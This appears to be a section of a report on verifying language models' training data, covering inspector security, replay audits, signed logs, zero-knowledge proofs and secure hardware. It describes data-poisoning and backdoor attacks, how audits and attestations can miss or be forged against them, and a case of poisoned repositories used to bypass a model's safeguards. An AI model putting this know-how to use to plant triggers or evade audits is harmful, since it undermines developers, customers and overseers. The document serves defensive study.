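Each person given access to training data or weights is another person an attacker can bribe, trick or hack. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, thieves stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both near misses and increased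 its spending on security.

METR (2026) had described its safeguards in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing. Working on the company's own premises and equipment further reduces the risk of a leak, because the data never have to leave. OpenAI's secured room for the authors' lawyers followed the same principle.

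Security is therefore a good reason to control how inspectors work, but not to refuse inspection. Developers already trust many employees and contractors with sensitive material, and six more would be a small addition. The danger would grow if every customer and regulator wanted its own team, so it would make sense for them to share the results of a few trusted inspections.

Protecting secrets can conflict with protecting the inspectors' independence. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff can enter, partly to screen for security problems, but a company could misuse this power to exclude its toughest critics. It helps that Transluce can take disputes over its conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, although both are part of OpenAI or its parent foundation.

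### Checking the inspectors

A customer who reads that evaluators found no sign of poisoning has to trust strangers' judgement of evidence it can't see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge their work. Cotra, who helped write one of METR's investigations, accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't think outsiders should also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. She adds that publication would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

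Cotra also thinks companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence instead. Most claims about training data are also too vague. Evaluators could check a claim that the developer had searched every document for a listed set of triggers, but not a claim that "we use a variety of techniques" to clean data.

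As another safeguard, a developer could let a second team repeat part of an inspection without telling it the first team's result. Two clean results would be more convincing than one, unless both teams used the same method and so could miss the same problems. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

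Developers could also test the inspectors, much as Anthropic did in 2025. Someone outside the inspection team could plant sets of poisoned documents in a copy of the training data and see how many the inspectors found. This would be cheap, because nobody would have to train a model on the copy. If the inspectors found every one of 29 planted sets, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the inspectors would miss fewer than one in ten sets of that kind (0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047). The developer could publish this figure without revealing any of its data, and customers would know how far they could rely on a clean inspection to rule out the kinds of poison in the test. The figure wouldn't cover kinds that the people planting the documents hadn't thought of.

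## Proof-of-training-data: signed records, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

An inspector who reads every document in a dataset still needs evidence that the developer trained the model on exactly that dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any procedure that would provide this evidence *Proof-of-Training-Data*, and proposes tests that require far less computation than repeating the training.

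### Replaying parts of the training run

In their protocol, the developer gives an auditor a transcript of the training run, which contains the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints that developers save regularly anyway. The auditor can see all of this and has to be trusted with it.

The developer must also fix the random numbers before training. Training uses them to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, and a program generates them all from one number, called a seed. In the protocol, the seed depends on the data:

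*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>*a*</sub>) ∘ *r*),

where *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*a*</sub> are the documents, *H* computes a cryptographic fingerprint, ∘ joins fingerprints end to end, and *r* is a number the developer picks so that it can train on the same data more than once. Changing one comma in one document produces an unrelated seed and a completely different order. A developer who later submitted a cleaned dataset would find that its order didn't match the checkpoints. The rule should also block the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because a trainer can no longer choose the starting weights.

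Next, the auditor repeats some segments of the training. Starting from one checkpoint, *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, the auditor trains on the declared data and compares the result, *Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub>, with the developer's next checkpoint, *W*<sub>*i*</sub>. The two rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The auditor therefore accepts the segment if

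‖*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖ + ‖*W*<sub>*i*</sub> − *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>‖) < *ε*,

which means that the two results are close together compared with how far the training moved the weights. Repeating every segment would cost as much as the original run, so the auditor chooses the segments that look suspicious and a few others at random.

### The overfitting test

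The auditor can check all the segments with a cheaper test. Choi and colleagues noticed that a model briefly predicts documents it has just trained on better than it predicts similar new ones. They measure this with the model's *loss*, which is high when it predicts a document badly. The memorisation of a document *d* at checkpoint *W* is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out documents) − (loss on *d*).

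The held-out documents are those the seed assigned to be left out of training. The test uses the change in *M* over a segment, *M*(*d*, *W*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *M*(*d*, *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

Suppose the developer says that a document belongs to the seventh segment. Before that segment, the model's loss is 3.19 on the document and 3.20 on the held-out ones, so *M* is 0.01. Afterwards the losses are 3.08 and 3.18, so *M* is 0.10. The rise of 0.09 suggests that the model trained on the document, but a rise for one document could be due to chance. The auditor therefore samples 100 documents from the segment and counts how many have a rise in *M* greater than the median for the whole training set. If the developer had lied about the order, about 50 would exceed the median, and 70 or more would do so by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

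Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Memorisation of each data segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, as expected. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in the larger models and faded towards the end of training in the smallest.

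A 1% sample of the data was usually enough. For each segment, the auditor calculates the loss on four such samples, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text. The total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training, plus whatever the auditor uses to repeat segments.

The test detected several kinds of forgery, including joining the beginning of one training run to the end of another and inventing checkpoints by averaging two real ones. It could also flag segments in which the researchers had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the data.

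It can't detect undeclared additions, because the auditor doesn't have the extra documents to test, but repeating the segment's training can. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of web text, the weights moved unusually far, and the auditor's result didn't match the checkpoint. But they say their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and that it can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

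This falls far short of what is needed to detect the 250-document attack. Suppose a run on 260 million documents has 100 equal segments, and a dishonest developer puts all 250 poisoned documents into one of them. They make up about 0.01% of that segment, roughly 500 times less than the 5% in the experiment. Even an auditor who happened to repeat that segment would probably mistake their effect for rounding error.

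The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because there the model trains on its own attempts at tasks. Those attempts don't exist when training starts, so the seed can't depend on them. This is a bigger gap now than in 2023, because leading developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

### Proof-of-Learning and exact replay

Choi and colleagues built on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was designed instead to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it. The owner logs checkpoints and the order of the data, and a judge repeats some of the training steps. Experiments by Jia and Yaghini's team suggested that forging a log would take a thief at least as much computing as honest training.

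All seven of its authors later helped show that this was wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), they forged logs with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. The judge has to tolerate rounding differences, so a forger can invent steps small enough to fit within the tolerance. To save time, the judge checks only the largest steps, so a forger can control which steps get checked. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works. The fixed seed and the overfitting test block the published attacks, but Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved their scheme secure.

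If training gave exactly the same result every time, verifiers would not have to allow for small differences that forgers could exploit. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers achieved this. They published the data, a fingerprint for every step, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software that can repeat any step on an ordinary computer with an identical result. This made the main calculations several times slower than usual. Partly for that reason, the team trained on about a tenth as much text as Ai2 had used for a similar model, and OPEN-1B does worse on benchmarks.

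*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning that a customer pays another company to do. The company records a fingerprint of each step and seals the record before anyone knows which steps the auditor will check. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three violations. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. The company had reported that the weights did not change in that step, but the auditor measured a change. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Making the arithmetic repeatable slowed the training of models this size by 13% to 50%.

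Exact replay would expose even one undeclared example, but only if the auditor repeats the step that used it. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, 50 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor, and in batches of 32 they would fit into two steps. An auditor who picked 10 of 200 steps at random would include at least one of those two only about 10% of the time. The real chance of catching them is somewhat higher because the auditor also repeats the steps between the last checkpoint and each chosen step. To be certain of catching them, the auditor would have to repeat the whole run, which is practical for a small fine-tuning job but not for pretraining.

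### Three alternatives to replay

Replay requires the developer to show its data to somebody. Signed records, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can all link a model to its training data while keeping the data private.

| Method | What it proves | To whom | What stays secret | What people have to trust | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The repeated steps match the declared data and code | An auditor with inside access | Nothing, from the auditor | The auditor's discretion, and the steps nobody repeated | Research, and one small open model |
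| Signed records | Who vouched for a file or log entry, and that it hasn't changed since | Anyone with the signer's public key | The contents, if the developer publishes only fingerprints | The signer's honesty and its control of the key | Some developers sign released weights, but records of pretraining are rarely public |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A stated computation on committed data gave the stated result | Anyone | The data and weights, but usually not the model's design | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | Research only |
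| Secure hardware | A particular program ran on particular data | Anyone who accepts the chipmaker's signature | The data and weights | The chipmaker, and the physical security of the machine | Common for running models, but apparently not for training leading ones |

### Signed records

A model's bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the model's ingredients, such as datasets, base model and software, with their versions and fingerprints. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now also have fields for models and datasets.

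In model signing, the developer signs a fingerprint of the finished weights file so that a buyer can tell whether anyone has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common tool for this in 2025. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models, and Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. A signature would reveal that an intruder had swapped the weights on a download site, but not that the model was poisoned before the developer signed it.

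A tamper-evident log extends this protection to the history of a project. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(entry<sub>*i*</sub> ∘ *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

If the developer publishes the latest fingerprint every evening, nobody can change an old entry unnoticed, because the later fingerprints would no longer match the published ones. Had OpenAI kept such a log for the two collections of books it used for GPT-3 and later deleted, an inspector could have checked whether any surviving copy matched the original.

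In Xia and colleagues' tests, computing and storing the fingerprints added less than 1% to training time. Saving enough to reconstruct every step would take far more storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, so keeping a copy for each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the record. A log prevents the developer from changing its account later, but the account may have been false from the start. If an employee secretly adds documents to the training data after the last log entry, the log won't show them. To catch this, an auditor would have to replay the training or get a proof that it used only the logged data.

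### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a developer convince anyone that it had trained a model correctly on committed data without revealing the data or the weights. It works because checking an answer can be much easier than computing it. For example, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer *C*, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems apply similar random checks to every operation in training, and use cryptographic commitments to hide the numbers.

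Checking the proof is therefore fast, but producing it is slow, because the developer has to commit to the intermediate values and convert every operation into equations. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model, because it is longer and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

Cryptographic proofs of training have moved from small image classifiers to mid-sized language models in a few years. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZKAudit, which proves the training of image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights, using LoRA to keep the work manageable. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the computational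 requirements of its own system and of earlier ones, including Kaizen.

| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | 10 million weights | One training step | About 15 minutes |
| ZKAudit (2024) | 3.5 million weights | One training step on one image | Up to 5.5 minutes |
| zkLoRA (2025) | 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step on one example | 2 to 4 minutes, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments |
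| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion weights | A test of the finished model on 512 tokens | About 2 minutes |

The last of these is fast because it proves only the model's test scores, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some test passages, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. The auditor could compare scores for two groups of people to measure bias without obtaining the weights. But like any test on chosen inputs, it could miss a backdoor. Liang and colleagues estimated the time by measuring the main operations separately and adding them up.

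The zkLoRA figures give a rough idea of how far these methods are from being practical for a frontier model. For the slowest model with 13 billion weights, one example took 803 seconds, with 249 for the proof and 554 for commitments. If the example was about 2,000 tokens long, the same kind of chip could have done ordinary training on it in a little over a second, so the whole process took roughly 600 times as long as training. At that ratio, proving three months of pretraining would take about 150 years on the same chips. That estimate is optimistic because pretraining changes all the weights, while zkLoRA proves changes only to the small set that LoRA adds.

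Better methods could narrow the gap quickly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a proving time of about 17 seconds per training step on 2,048 tokens, and a laptop can check a combined proof of 10,000 steps in about an eighth of a second. If that proving speed held for a model with 13 billion weights, the proving time would fall from 150 years to between three and four. This is still too slow for pretraining, but a developer could already consider proving a small fine-tuning job.

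### Secure hardware

Secure hardware avoids most of this overhead by relying on trust in the chipmaker. Some processors have a protected mode that encrypts memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter its contents. When a training program starts in this mode, the chip takes a fingerprint of the program. The program then checks that the data match the developer's published commitment, trains the model, and outputs a fingerprint of the weights. Finally, the chip uses a key the manufacturer built in to sign a statement, called an *attestation*, that this program produced these weights from these data.

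*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that zero-knowledge proofs are better for people who want to trust only cryptography and need evidence they can recheck later, while secure hardware is better for those willing to trust the chip.

The slowdown depends on the task. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that protected mode slowed typical language-model queries on one Nvidia H100 chip by less than 7%. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange results, and in protected mode they must encrypt everything they exchange. In 2025, Murali Annavaram's group at the University of Southern California found that training on several protected chips took about eight times as long on average, mainly because of this encryption. Nvidia's newer chips have built-in encryption for the connections between chips, which should reduce the slowdown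 considerably.

More seriously, people with physical access to the machines have broken the protection. In October 2025, a team including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue announced TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a machine's memory, they extracted the secret keys that sign attestations, which allowed them to forge attestations. They also showed how to use the attack to undermine Nvidia's protected mode. Intel and AMD say their designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable if the customer trusts the cloud company guarding the machines, but much less reassuring if the developer is the one being checked, because a developer with its own data centre can open the machines whenever it likes.

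An outside party could guard the machines, or seal them and inspect the seals. With that protection, attestation would be the most practical way to prove which data a large training run used while keeping the data secret. Companies already use attestation widely for running models. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, lets an iPhone confirm which software a server is running before sending it a request. AI developers could use the same method to show customers that an online service runs the weights an auditor examined.

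### A check on secret data, from commitment to verdict

Even a perfect proof that a developer trained a model on the declared data doesn't show that the data are clean. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. They report that DeepSeek trained R1 on this text and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. If so, a signed log of R1's training would have listed the poisoned repositories accurately, and a zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that DeepSeek trained on them correctly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZKAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning, and Xia and colleagues leave harmful data that a company has honestly declared out of scope.

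A developer can also prove the result of a check on the data. With ZKAudit, a customer and a developer can agree on any program, which the developer runs on the committed data, publishing only the answer and a proof that it is correct. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its Arabic-speaking customers, and a developer offers to fine-tune a model with 13 billion weights on 10,000 secret conversations. The bank wants at least 20% of the conversations to be in Arabic and none to link to an unapproved website.

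1. The developer adds a random number to each conversation, so that nobody can identify the text by guessing it and comparing fingerprints. It combines all the fingerprints into one and publishes that, along with a fingerprint of the base model.
2. The bank now supplies its checking program, which counts Arabic conversations and unapproved links. Because the developer has already committed to the data, it can't rewrite them to suit the program.
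3. A public source of random numbers determines the order of the conversations. The developer fine-tunes the model, proves each step and publishes a fingerprint of the final weights. At 803 seconds per conversation, one pass through the data takes about 2,200 hours on one chip, which would cost around $4,500 at $2 an hour.
4. The developer runs the checking program and publishes the results with a proof. A similar check by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cost about 10 cents per image, which suggests something like $1,000.
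5. The bank verifies the proofs. They show that 2,140 conversations are in Arabic and three contain unapproved links, so the data pass the language check and fail the other. The developer removes the three conversations, publishes a new commitment and trains again. This time both counts meet the bank's conditions, and the bank accepts the model with the matching fingerprint.

The bank has learned two facts about data it has never seen, without having to trust the developer. But the value of those facts depends on how well the program checks the data. If it mistakes some Persian conversations for Arabic, the proof confirms the wrong count. The program would also pass 50 conversations that teach the chatbot to approve any transfer when a customer mentions a certain village, because they contain no links. The proof would still be valid, even though the model had a backdoor.

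A better filter could still miss unfamiliar kinds of poison. Choosing the filter after the commitment helps, because an attacker can't test the poison against it in advance. The bank's checks also have to be limited. If the bank could ask whether the data contained each of a million sentences, it could gradually reconstruct the data.

A proof of this kind could give a buyer nearly all the evidence they need about dataset bias, because counting languages or sources measures it directly. Cost is the main obstacle for pretraining data. At 10 cents a document, checking 260 million documents would cost $26 million, not including the cost of proving that the developer trained on them. A developer could instead run the counting program on secure hardware, or let an auditor run it on a random sample of the committed documents.

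### Combining records with audits

Banerjee and Aarne propose record-keeping as one of several ways to protect AI integrity, by which they mean keeping AI systems free of secret or unauthorised changes. Developers would store training data where nobody can alter it unnoticed, and log every filter and change they apply. For web pages, the log would include the address and the time of collection. For text written by a model, it would identify the model, which matters because subliminal learning works best between versions of the same model. At least two people would have to approve any change to a dataset or filter.

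Developers would also sign a record for each checkpoint, listing its data sources, settings and test results, and run automated audits of the model throughout training. Together, the records and audits would narrow the search for poisoned data. Suppose a run on 260 million documents has 100 checkpoints, and a scan finds a backdoor in the sixtieth but not the fifty-ninth. Investigators would then only need to search the 2.6 million documents used between the two. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about 2,600 clean documents instead of 260,000, and one person could read the 2,600 in about 130 hours. This would work best against an insider who added the poison all at once. It would help less against poisoned documents from the web, which would probably be scattered through the whole run, as they were in the 250-document experiment.

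After release, the developer would regularly check that the weights its service is running match the signed fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne would extend this check to the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, because an attacker could hide a backdoor's trigger there and activate the backdoor for every user.

They don't expect these measures to guarantee that a model is safe, so they also recommend monitoring models in use and limiting what the models can do without supervision. They describe all of these defences as underdeveloped, and warn that some would slow developers' work enough to discourage them from adopting the measures voluntarily.

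That objection hardly applies to fingerprints and signed logs, which take little work to produce and reveal nothing about the data. Delay is a bigger problem, because a developer can't create a trustworthy log for a model it has already trained. If it commits to its data now, it can apply more efficient proofs or better filters to the same data when they become available.
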